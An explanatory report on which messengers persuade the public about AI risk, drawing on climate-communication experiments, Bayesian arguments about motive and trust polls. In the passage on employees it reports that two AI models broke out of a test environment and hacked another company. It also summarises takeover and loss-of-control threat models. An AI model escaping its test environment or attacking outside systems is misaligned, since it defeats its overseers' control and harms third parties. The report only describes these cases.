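# Who Should Warn the Public About AI Risk: Lessons From Research on Climate Messengers

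## Who is warning about AI, and what is a messenger effect?

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from executives of the companies that build it, scientists who invented its methods, and employees, ethicists, campaigners, clergy and politicians. The gravest is the extinction warning, which says that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Other warnings concern harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests. Researchers who study persuasion use *messenger* to mean the person or organization that the audience believes is behind a warning. For decades they have tested whether people respond differently to the same words from a different messenger, and much of this research has been about climate change. Few experiments have been about AI, so anyone deciding who should warn the public about it has to draw on the climate findings and judge which of them also apply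 to AI.

### The two open letters of 2023

The fear of machines escaping human control is much older than the AI companies that now voice it. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The mass media took up the fear in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, when two open letters appeared about ten weeks apart.

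The Future of Life Institute published the first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute's founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Fortune (2023). The letter's signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They feared propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation, and they did not want to leave such matters to "unelected tech leaders". The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. Signers include the leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018, according to Communications of the ACM. The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company did not sign.

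Some of the scholars whose work the letter cites rejected it. Its footnotes include "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and another colleague. Mitchell objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Reuters also reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Musk's own position looked awkward too after the letter came out, when news reports said he was backing a rival to ChatGPT, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) recounts.

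The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May 2023. In its 22 words, the signatories declare only that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks that underlie modern AI. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed, and neither had any leader of Meta, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

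The statement was odd because company leaders signed it. Executives normally vouch for their products and leave warnings to academics. As Roose observed, these leaders were racing one another to build a technology while arguing that it posed grave risks and needed tighter regulation. The academics had addressed their demands to the companies in March, but in May they signed the same one-sentence statement as the companies' leaders.

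Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of interventions would have diluted the statement's message, and the short wording let people sign even if they disagreed about remedies. It also let a chief executive sign without promising to do anything. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, dismissed the statement as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

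### Who warns, and of what

All of these people call AI dangerous, but they do not have the same danger in mind.

Company leaders mostly warn that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to control them or defend against their misuse. Altman said in July 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In September, he and Amodei both called for slower progress. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and that Musk, who went on to start a rival AI company, has put the risk as high as 20%.

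Hinton's estimate, 10% to 20% for extinction, is close to theirs. His situation is very different because he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely and won a Nobel Prize the next year. Prize-winning researchers such as Hinton and Bengio warn mainly about losing control of systems smarter than people. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton admitted he had assumed throughout his career that smarter-than-human networks would be a good thing (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He now compares supervising one to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Bengio's warning from the same month is quoted in the title of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

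Employees share these fears and also object to secrecy. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) listed risks from entrenched inequality to human extinction, and protested that confidentiality agreements kept staff quiet. Of the thirteen signers, six current or former OpenAI employees withheld their names. Two years later, more than 1,200 employees of rival companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Amodei also signed the statement, so the distinction between employees and company leaders is not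 clean. Other employees resign, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026 with a post that drew over 110 million views.

AI ethicists such as Gebru and Bender warn about present harms, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames "the acts of people and corporations" that deploy automated systems, and calls on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. An essay in Scientific American lists more of these harms, including expanding surveillance, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

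Among the outsiders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have spent many years studying how smarter-than-human machines might behave, give the starkest warning. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a sufficiently clever AI would develop goals that conflict with human ones and would easily win the conflict. In his endorsement of the book, the philosopher Huw Price notes that people often dismiss AI warnings as advertising, but that these two do not come from the industry.

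Outside campaign groups are also warning about AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a petition to ban superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted the signatories' ideological diversity, and more than 134,000 people have since signed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists former Donald Trump aide Steve Bannon beside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore also signed and called creating such machines both dangerous and immoral.

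Religious figures tend to raise moral concerns first. Pope Leo XIV released an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026 and warned at its presentation against uses of technology that foster exclusion and domination, according to the Diocese of Hamilton's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical Letter, Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

Politicians more often repeat other people's warnings and call for legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws warned in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) that the companies' "rush" could cause a catastrophe. Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited "serious warnings from the people building them" in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). A voter who reads his words encounters two messengers, Gottheimer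 and the engineers, and may believe only one of them.

### How researchers measure a messenger effect

The public's reaction to real warnings cannot show who persuades best, because each group has its own message. If Hinton's lecture alarms people more than Altman's podcast appearance does, the cause may be Hinton himself, his words, or the sort of person who goes to lectures. Researchers avoid this problem with a *survey experiment*, which assigns respondents at random to different texts so that researchers can tell whether the texts caused differences in the answers.

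To see how a messenger effect is measured, suppose researchers randomly assign 1,500 adults to three groups of 500. Two groups read the same prediction that within ten years companies will build AI systems they cannot switch off. One group sees it under the name of an AI company's chief executive, and the other sees it under the name of a retired computer science professor. The third group reads nothing. Everyone then rates their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

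| What the group read | Mean concern |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 |
| Paragraph from the chief executive | 5.2 |
| The same paragraph from the professor | 5.8 |

The *messenger effect* is the difference in an audience's response when the same message comes from different messengers. Here it is 5.8 minus 5.2, or 0.6 points. The comparison with the people who read nothing instead tests whether the warning worked at all.

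Chance alone would produce some gap between any two groups. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and each group has 500 people, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.16. The plausible range for the messenger effect is roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points. The executive's 0.2-point gain over silence is too small to distinguish from zero. With only 50 people in each group, the standard error would rise to 0.5, and the professor's lead over the executive would also be too small to distinguish from zero.

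Researchers usually explain such gaps by *source credibility*, or how believable an audience finds a messenger. They commonly split it into expertise (whether the messenger seems to know the subject) and trustworthiness (whether the messenger seems likely to speak honestly). Respondents might well rate the invented executive above the professor on knowledge of the company but below the professor on honesty. Such differences can't be inferred from the 0.6-point gap alone, so a careful experimenter also asks respondents to rate each messenger's expertise and trustworthiness.

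### Why climate change, and where the comparison strains

Climate change is the obvious place to look for evidence because researchers have run experiments of this kind on it for decades, with scientists, politicians and religious leaders as the messengers. Like AI, it is also a technical risk that most people cannot check for themselves. Nobody can feel a one-degree rise in the planet's average temperature, and hardly anyone can inspect an AI model for hidden aims, so people rely on those they trust.

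Organised opposition is another feature the two issues share. Fossil-fuel companies and their allies spent years disputing climate science. In early 2023, large technology firms were lobbying European legislators to keep general-purpose AI systems out of the EU's AI Act, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory study summarised in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023).

People close to both subjects have drawn the parallel between AI and climate change. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares Pope Leo's encyclical to what Pope Francis did for climate change a decade earlier.

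The comparison with climate change is weaker on timing. Climate change is slow, and its communicators have had decades to repeat their warnings. But Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who shared the stage with Hinton in Toronto, spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

Expert agreement is a more serious difference. About 97% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, but AI experts have no comparable consensus about extinction from AI. Hinton warns of the risk, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, disputes it. Many ethicists think extinction is the wrong question, and AI researchers' estimates vary widely in surveys. If scientists are persuasive on climate partly because so many colleagues agree with them, an AI scientist without that support may persuade fewer people.

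The other main difference is who gives the warnings. The companies with the most to lose from climate warnings mostly resisted them, whereas some of the companies with the most to gain from AI warn about it themselves. Audiences may believe a chief executive who calls the company's own product dangerous, because people tend to believe admissions that seem to go against the speaker's interest. Or they may hear the warning as a boast about the product's power. Brian Merchant, a Los Angeles Times columnist, took that view in March 2023, arguing that "apocalyptic doomsaying" helps a chief executive such as Altman sell the product. Climate researchers have had little occasion to test a warning from the head of an oil company, so their results are only indirect evidence of how audiences respond to warnings from AI executives.

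## Why would the same warning carry more weight from one person than another?

Psychologists have run experiments on expertise and trustworthiness, the two parts of source credibility, since the mid-twentieth century. Simple probability shows how much a warning's weight can also depend on what the audience believes about the speaker's motive.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students four articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Each article came in two versions, which drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts, and either version could carry a trusted or a distrusted name at the end. The submarine article was attributed for some students to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that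 designed the atomic bomb, and for others to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda.

The psychologists counted how often a student's opinion moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted the cases where it moved away. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted names and 6.6% for distrusted ones, such as Pravda. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, with 84% and 82% of quiz answers correct, so they had understood the articles from distrusted sources but were less willing to believe them.

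Four weeks later the gap had vanished. The net change had fallen to roughly 12% for the trusted names and risen to roughly 14% for the distrusted ones, as agreement with each group shifted. Hovland and other colleagues had earlier named such a delayed gain the "sleeper effect". In their 1951 paper, Hovland and Weiss attributed it to people remembering an argument after they stop connecting it with the person they distrusted. They did not expect this to happen when a speaker and a position are so closely associated that one brings the other to mind, which may be true of the best-known AI executives.

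The experiment was small, with 61 students in its main analysis. On one topic, the future of cinemas, the distrusted writer was slightly more persuasive. Every article carried a name, so we can't tell whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or Pravda's made it less so. The paired names also differed in both expertise and honesty. A Hollywood gossip columnist probably seemed less informed about the cinema business and less reliable than Fortune magazine.

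Later research mostly finds that credible sources persuade better. Pornpitakpan (2004) reached that conclusion in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, a review of five decades of research, but also found conditions in which credibility makes a source less persuasive. Dholakia and Sternthal (1977) describe one in *Highly Credible Sources*. When people inferred their attitudes from their own behaviour, a source of low credibility left them more favourable to its cause than a highly credible one did. This is probably because people who have gone along with an unimpressive person's request can't explain their behaviour by that person's authority, so they conclude that they must really agree.

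"Trustworthiness" also covers several things. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) defined a source's expertise as how closely people expect its reports to track the truth, and its bias as how far they expect those reports to lean to one side. They compared the distinction to the slope and intercept of a line. If a biased bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy, its owner can subtract two kilos, but a scale whose needle wanders at random is useless. Similarly, a listener who thinks a campaigner always exaggerates can discount the warning without dismissing it.

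People can think a speaker is honest and still doubt what he says because he seems biased. The psychologist Laura Wallace gave Courthouse News the example of a grandmother who calls her grandson the best footballer around. Everyone thinks she is honest, but nobody believes her. In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, 169 undergraduates read an invented story in which an aid worker recommended sending help to a particular place. Some also learned that he had worked there before. According to Science 2.0's *Fake News Or Just Bias Different From Our Own*, these students still thought him honest, expert and likeable, but they found his recommendation less credible than the other students did.

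Mimikama's *Almost as unbelievable as fake news* describes a follow-up in which a biased but honest source gained credibility by changing position, while a dishonest source gained none. Presumably, only strong evidence could have persuaded the honest source to change. This is encouraging for someone like Hinton, who changed his mind late in his career.

### Speaking against interest

If people discount what a speaker has a motive to say, they should give extra weight to what the speaker has a motive not to say. Researchers use the term *speaking against interest* for saying something that the audience expects will lose the speaker money, status or allies.

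In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. A convicted criminal and a prosecutor each argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less, but when he argued for more, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor, even though people's opinion of criminals in general had not improved.

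In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken described two suspicions listeners might have about a speaker. One is *knowledge bias*, where the speaker's background has given them a distorted picture of the facts. The other is *reporting bias*, where the speaker sees the facts clearly but won't report them honestly, for example because the audience wouldn't like it. Students in their experiment read a speech in which a candidate for mayor attacked a company for polluting a river. The candidate was more persuasive when the students had reason to expect him to defend the company, either because he had ties to business or because he was addressing the company's supporters. When he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, the students also doubted his sincerity.

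The distinction is useful for AI because people distrust different messengers for different reasons. Those who distrust a chief executive's warning mostly suspect reporting bias, meaning they think he knows the truth but says whatever raises money. Sceptics of Yudkowsky are more likely to suspect knowledge bias, believing that he is sincere but that decades among people with the same fear have distorted his judgement. An executive could answer the charge by giving up his job and shares, but no sacrifice would answer doubts about Yudkowsky's judgement.

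It is less certain how much reluctance adds. When communication researchers compared reluctant, neutral and biased speakers, the reluctant and neutral ones were about equally persuasive, and both were more persuasive than the biased one. This suggests that most of the gain comes from appearing unbiased.

### The arithmetic of motive

A careful listener should use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to decide how much a warning changes their view. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. When they hear a warning, they should multiply those odds by the probability that this speaker would warn if the technology were dangerous, divided by the probability that the speaker would warn if it were safe.

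Suppose an independent scientist would warn with probability 0.8 about a dangerous technology and 0.2 about a safe one. The ratio is 4, so the odds rise to 1 to 1 and the listener's belief rises to 50%. Written out in full:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

The same calculation for two other speakers gives very different answers.

| Speaker, as the listener sees them | Chance of warning if dangerous | Chance of warning if safe | Ratio | Belief after the warning |
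|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scientist | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| Someone who profits from alarm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 25% |
| Someone who loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 83% |

A speaker who profits from alarm is just as likely as the scientist to warn of a real danger, but their warning changes the listener's belief less because they would probably have given it even if there were no danger. A speaker who loses by warning usually keeps quiet, even about real dangers, so a warning from them has few explanations other than a real danger. For the same reason, their silence lowers the listener's belief in the danger only from 20% to 13%.

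All these probabilities are the listener's own guesses, and they may be wrong. After hearing the same speech by the same chief executive, a listener who thinks alarm attracts investors can reach a probability of 25%, while one who thinks it invites regulation can reach 83%.

A third listener can't tell which motive the executive has and gives each even odds. After the warning, this listener should put the probability of danger at 33%, well below the 54% midpoint between the other two listeners. Averaged over the two motives, the executive would warn with probability 0.6 if the technology were dangerous and 0.31 if it were safe, a ratio of only 1.9. The warning is also evidence about the motive. People who profit from alarm warn much more often than people who lose by it, so the third listener should now think it 87% likely that the executive profits. An executive who wants to be believed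 therefore needs to give listeners a reason to doubt that profit is the motive.

The signatures on an open letter add up only if the signatories judged separately. Two independent scientists would raise the listener's belief from 20% to 80%, and three would raise it to 94%. If ten people all adopted one colleague's opinion, their signatures would count as one and raise that belief only to 50%.

Even a suspicion that scientists copied one another removes most of the value of their agreement. Suppose a listener learns that all ten scientists approached by a campaign have signed, and thinks there is a 50% chance that they all relied on a single judgement. The listener's belief that the danger is real then rises to only 53%. Ten people judging separately would all warn of a real danger only about one time in nine, so unanimous signing makes a shared judgement more likely. Real petitions are even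 harder to interpret because they don't list the people who refused to sign.

A listener should count the roughly 350 names on the 2023 extinction statement as fewer than 350 separate pieces of evidence, because some signers may have copied others or shared a motive. The three company heads who signed are rivals, so they are less likely than colleagues to copy one another. But a listener who thinks they share a motive should still count their signatures as little more than one.

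### Costly signals

Speakers can also act in ways that show their motive. The economist Michael Spence explained how in "Job Market Signaling" (1973), using hiring as his example. Employers cannot see directly which applicants are able, but they can infer it from a degree if able people find degrees easier to earn, even if the course taught nothing useful. If a degree were equally easy for everyone, everyone would get one and employers could not use it to tell applicants apart.

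A *costly signal* is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would lose too much by doing it. For example, an engineer who resigns over safety might give up shares worth $2 million and gain fame worth $500,000. An opportunist would stay, since leaving means a net loss of $1.5 million. Someone who believes the company is endangering everybody might find staying worse than losing the money. In the table's terms, the resignation lowers the chance that this person would be warning about a safe technology. People usually give up much less by signing an open letter, so a signature is weaker evidence of sincerity.

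A personal sacrifice makes a warning more credible only if the audience knows about it and the sacrifice is real. A resignation is weak evidence if a better-paid job was waiting. Even a ruinous sacrifice is evidence only of sincerity. It answers a charge of reporting bias but not one of knowledge bias, because people have given up a great deal for beliefs that were false.

### A Republican denies the "death panels"

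The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested how well an unlikely source could correct a political rumour. During the fight over President Obama's health reform, a rumour spread that old people would have to meet government officials to discuss euthanasia. In May 2010, Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, showed 1,701 American adults different versions of a news story about the rumour, or no story. One version carried only the rumour. Another added a correction quoting the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older people. Two more versions kept that correction and ended with a denial, one from a Democratic congressman and the other from a Republican senator, John Isakson.

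Berinsky then asked respondents whether the rumour was true. He focused mainly on those who had passed two attention checks, because someone skimming could easily miss whose name was at the end. The figures are the percentages who rejected the rumour.

| Version of the story | All respondents | Attentive respondents |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% |
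| The same, plus a Democrat's denial | 54% | 60% |
| The same, plus a Republican's denial | 58% | 69% |

The Republican did best, and among attentive readers he did best with both Democrats and Republicans. This counts against the idea that people simply follow their own party's politicians. It fits a formal model by the political scientist Randall Calvert, in which advice from a biased adviser is most informative when it goes against the bias. Berinsky (2017) later advised anyone fighting a rumour to look for a speaker who goes against their own bias in this way. In MIT News' *Rumors have it*, he suggested that neutral bodies are a weak alternative because voters no longer believe anyone is neutral.

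The evidence is weaker than that advice implies. Among all respondents, the Republican's correction did only one point better than the non-partisan one. His nine-point lead among attentive readers was not statistically significant at the 5% level against either the non-partisan correction (p = 0.068) or the Democrat's (p = 0.147). *Rumors and Health Care Reform* found a clearer difference in support for the reform itself, which was 48% after the Republican's denial and 37% after the Democrat's (p = 0.027). Isakson was also not speaking purely against his own interest, because he had helped to draft the provisions behind the rumour and so was defending his own work.

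The effect was also short-lived. When Berinsky questioned attentive respondents again about a week later, rejection of the rumour in the Republican group had fallen by about ten points, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. A single surprising speaker may get people to listen without changing their minds for long. Climate researchers have tried a similar approach with conservative and religious messengers, who share the audience's identity as well as surprising it.

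### When the messenger matters most

According to dual-process theories of persuasion, people weigh the arguments in a message when the subject matters to them and they have time. Otherwise, they use shortcuts based on the speaker, such as "experts are usually right" or "I like her".

In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman asked students to listen to a proposal for a compulsory final examination. Some heard that it might begin at their university the next year, and others that it was ten years away. The proposal came either from a national commission on higher education or from a class at a local high school, and its arguments were either strong or weak. Students who might have to take the examination responded mainly to the arguments, while those who would have graduated long before it began responded mainly to the source.

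Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, found the same pattern with likeability. People who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and liking the speaker made no difference. The others were swayed by a likeable speaker but not by the extra arguments.

Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin doubt that listeners fully separate the speaker from the argument. In their experiment, strong arguments persuaded people partly by making the source seem more expert, especially to those who felt they knew little about the subject. An unknown researcher who gives a good explanation may therefore gain some of the authority that a famous one already has.

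Berinsky's results seem to show the opposite, since the messenger made more difference to attentive readers. But his readers first had to notice a name at the end of an article, and people can pay enough attention to notice who is speaking without caring enough to examine the argument.

Extinction from AI probably sounds remote to many people, and the arguments are technical, so the theory predicts that they will rely heavily on who is giving the warning. A programmer who fears for her job may examine the reasons more closely. However, the 2023 extinction statement gave no reasons, so even careful readers had little to judge it by except the names of the signatories.

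## Whom does the public trust to speak about AI?

When people judge a warning by its messenger, they start from their existing opinion of that messenger. Pollsters measure this as *stated trust*, meaning whom people say they trust when asked. In recent polls, Americans say they trust university researchers and international bodies more than AI companies and their leaders. Scientists in general have a good reputation in most of the world, but Americans view "AI scientists" less favorably than climate scientists.

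### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have the lowest trust figures. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national survey of American adults released on 30 September, found that 45% had no trust at all in them and 29% had "not so much", a total of 74%. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot.

In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Added to the 74% who had little or no trust in the company leaders, that makes 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must belong to both groups. They share a fear that several of the leaders they distrust have voiced. Distrust of the industry clearly doesn't stop people from thinking AI is dangerous. It may be one of their reasons, since a technology is more frightening if you think the wrong people are building it.

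Most American voters also do not trust AI leaders to make decisions in society's best interests, according to Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that surveys on both sides of the Atlantic had found that people distrust the technology executives who promote AI. An earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March 2026, found that 76% of Americans thought companies were not open enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. People who believe that businesses hide things have reason to wonder what a chief executive is leaving out of a warning.

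The public may once have trusted technology companies more. In a survey of 2,000 Americans reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix B* (2019), 44% had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies to "develop AI in the best interests of the public". University researchers were only slightly ahead, at 50%, and Facebook was far behind at 19%. The survey is old enough that its questionnaire listed OpenAI as an example of a non-profit research organisation. Respondents also rated companies rather than their leaders, and their confidence in them to develop AI rather than their trust in general, so the gap between 44% then and Quinnipiac's 24% now is a poor measure of how far trust has fallen.

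### Researchers, international bodies and nobody

An October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute comes closer to asking who should warn the public. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and the petition to ban superintelligence. Its poll asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. It ran from 29 September to 5 October and had a margin of error of 2.2 points. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% chose AI researchers at universities or non-profits, or international bodies. Significantly fewer chose AI companies and their leaders.

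The 69% covers three kinds of messenger, so the share for any one of them is probably much smaller. The pollster's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), ranks university researchers first, followed by international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents said they trusted nobody.

The institute campaigns on this issue, and the result favours its position. Respondents also read descriptions of advanced AI which mentioned that critics warn of "extreme risks", and this may have influenced their later answers. The institute's sponsorship probably doesn't explain the low trust in companies, however, because Quinnipiac, which does not campaign, found much the same. So did the Pew Research Center. In its April 2025 figures, which the institute cites, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence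 in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The ranking of researchers above international bodies, and of both above journalists, has less independent support.

Some groups differ from the average in whom they trust, which matters to anyone planning a warning. Bryson Gillette tested how well respondents knew what AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits. Among people very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30% trusted nobody for guidance, compared with 20% of all adults, so concern about AI evidently doesn't make people more willing to trust those who share it.

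Most people get their information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Professors may be the most trusted messengers in the poll, but they usually reach the public through a reporter or a social media feed, and many readers will remember the headline and forget who said it.

### Why AI scientists score below climate scientists

University AI researchers did well in that poll compared with companies and journalists, but they do less well compared with other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found this by comparing American views of AI science, climate science and science in general, using samples from a national panel that recruits people at random. About 1,500 adults answered questions about climate science in November 2023. Two more samples, of 1,555 in February 2024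 and 1,716 in February 2025, answered the same questions about AI science and about science in general.

The questionnaire has 13 items, each scored from 1 to 5, which form five factors:

- Credibility covers whether scientists are competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
- Prudence covers whether they avoid causing unintended consequences, cutting corners and feeling superior to other people.
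- Unbiasedness covers whether their conclusions are fair and whether they can overcome their biases.
- Self-correction covers whether they catch mistakes, take responsibility for them and prevent fraud.
- Benefit covers whether their work helps the country and people like the respondent.

A higher score is always more favourable. The table shows the simple average of the published item scores for each factor.

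| Factor | AI science, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3.10 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| Prudence | 2.61 | 2.84 | 3.05 |
| Unbiasedness | 2.78 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| Self-correction | 3.06 | 3.17 | 3.10 |
| Benefit | 3.36 | 3.88 | 3.40 |

AI science scored lowest on every factor. In both years, its overall score was significantly lower than those of climate science and science in general, which did not differ significantly from each other.

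Walter and colleagues attribute the result to one part of prudence, the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. That item had AI's lowest score in both years, 2.26 and then 2.33, compared with 2.85 for science in general and 2.99 for climate science. Many people have this concern about science as a whole. In *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 36% of Americans agreed that science creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones, while 29% disagreed. The concern is stronger for AI, and novelty alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025 as more people used the technology.

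But the emphasis on prudence is too strong. Of the three prudence items, only unintended consequences shows a large gap between AI science and science in general, at 0.52 points. The other two gaps are 0.05 and 0.11. The gap on trustworthiness is slightly wider, at 0.59, and the gaps on shared values and personal benefit are about as wide. AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence but 2.97 for trustworthiness, almost exactly the middle of the scale. So Americans mostly accept that AI scientists know their subject, but are less sure of the scientists' honesty and values.

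For someone giving a warning, the low score for trustworthiness is the more worrying of the two, because people who doubt AI scientists' honesty may discount whatever they say. The belief that AI scientists unleash things they never intended counts against them as inventors, but it could make their warnings easier to believe, since people who hold it already accept much of what Hinton is saying.

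It is also unclear whether respondents took "AI scientists" to mean professors or the staff of OpenAI and Google. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, asked 2,780 Americans to each rate four scientific occupations drawn at random from a list of 45. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 5.05 for computer scientists and 5.04 for climatologists. The participants were paid online volunteers who leaned slightly liberal, which may have raised the climatologists' score. Still, these results give no sign that computer scientists have a poor reputation. Perhaps the term "AI" brings companies and products to mind, in which case readers might trust Bengio more if a newspaper called him a computer scientist. This guess would be easy to test.

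People trusted computer scientists and climatologists equally, but for different reasons. Computer scientists scored higher on competence (6.26 against 5.77) but lower on morality (5.24 against 5.44) and much lower on warmth (4.08 against 5.15). Gligorić and colleagues found that perceived morality was most closely tied to trust for scientists who work on contentious subjects, such as climatologists. If AI becomes as contentious as climate change, computer scientists' reputation for competence may earn them less trust than it does now.

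AI scientists do have one advantage over climate scientists. On the five-point scale that Walter and colleagues used, liberals rated climate science 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. The difference for AI science was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate science but 2% of the variation in views of AI science in 2025. Climate scientists therefore face an audience already divided by politics, while liberals and conservatives are both lukewarm about AI scientists. These data predate the disputes of 2026, and the later section on parties discusses whether the advantage will last.

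### Scientists in general, at home and abroad

The best international evidence is about trust in scientists in general. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, gave the same translated questionnaire to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust averaged 3.62 on a 1-to-5 scale. No country had low trust overall, although Russia and several other former Soviet republics ranked near the bottom.

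Worldwide, scientists are rated lowest on openness to other people's views, a milder form of the weakness in the American figures for AI science. They scored 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for benevolence and 3.33 for openness. Most people (78%) thought scientists were well qualified, and 57% thought most of them were honest, but only 42% thought they paid attention to what others think. Experts who warn about AI will therefore seldom need to prove their competence, and may gain more by answering objections in public.

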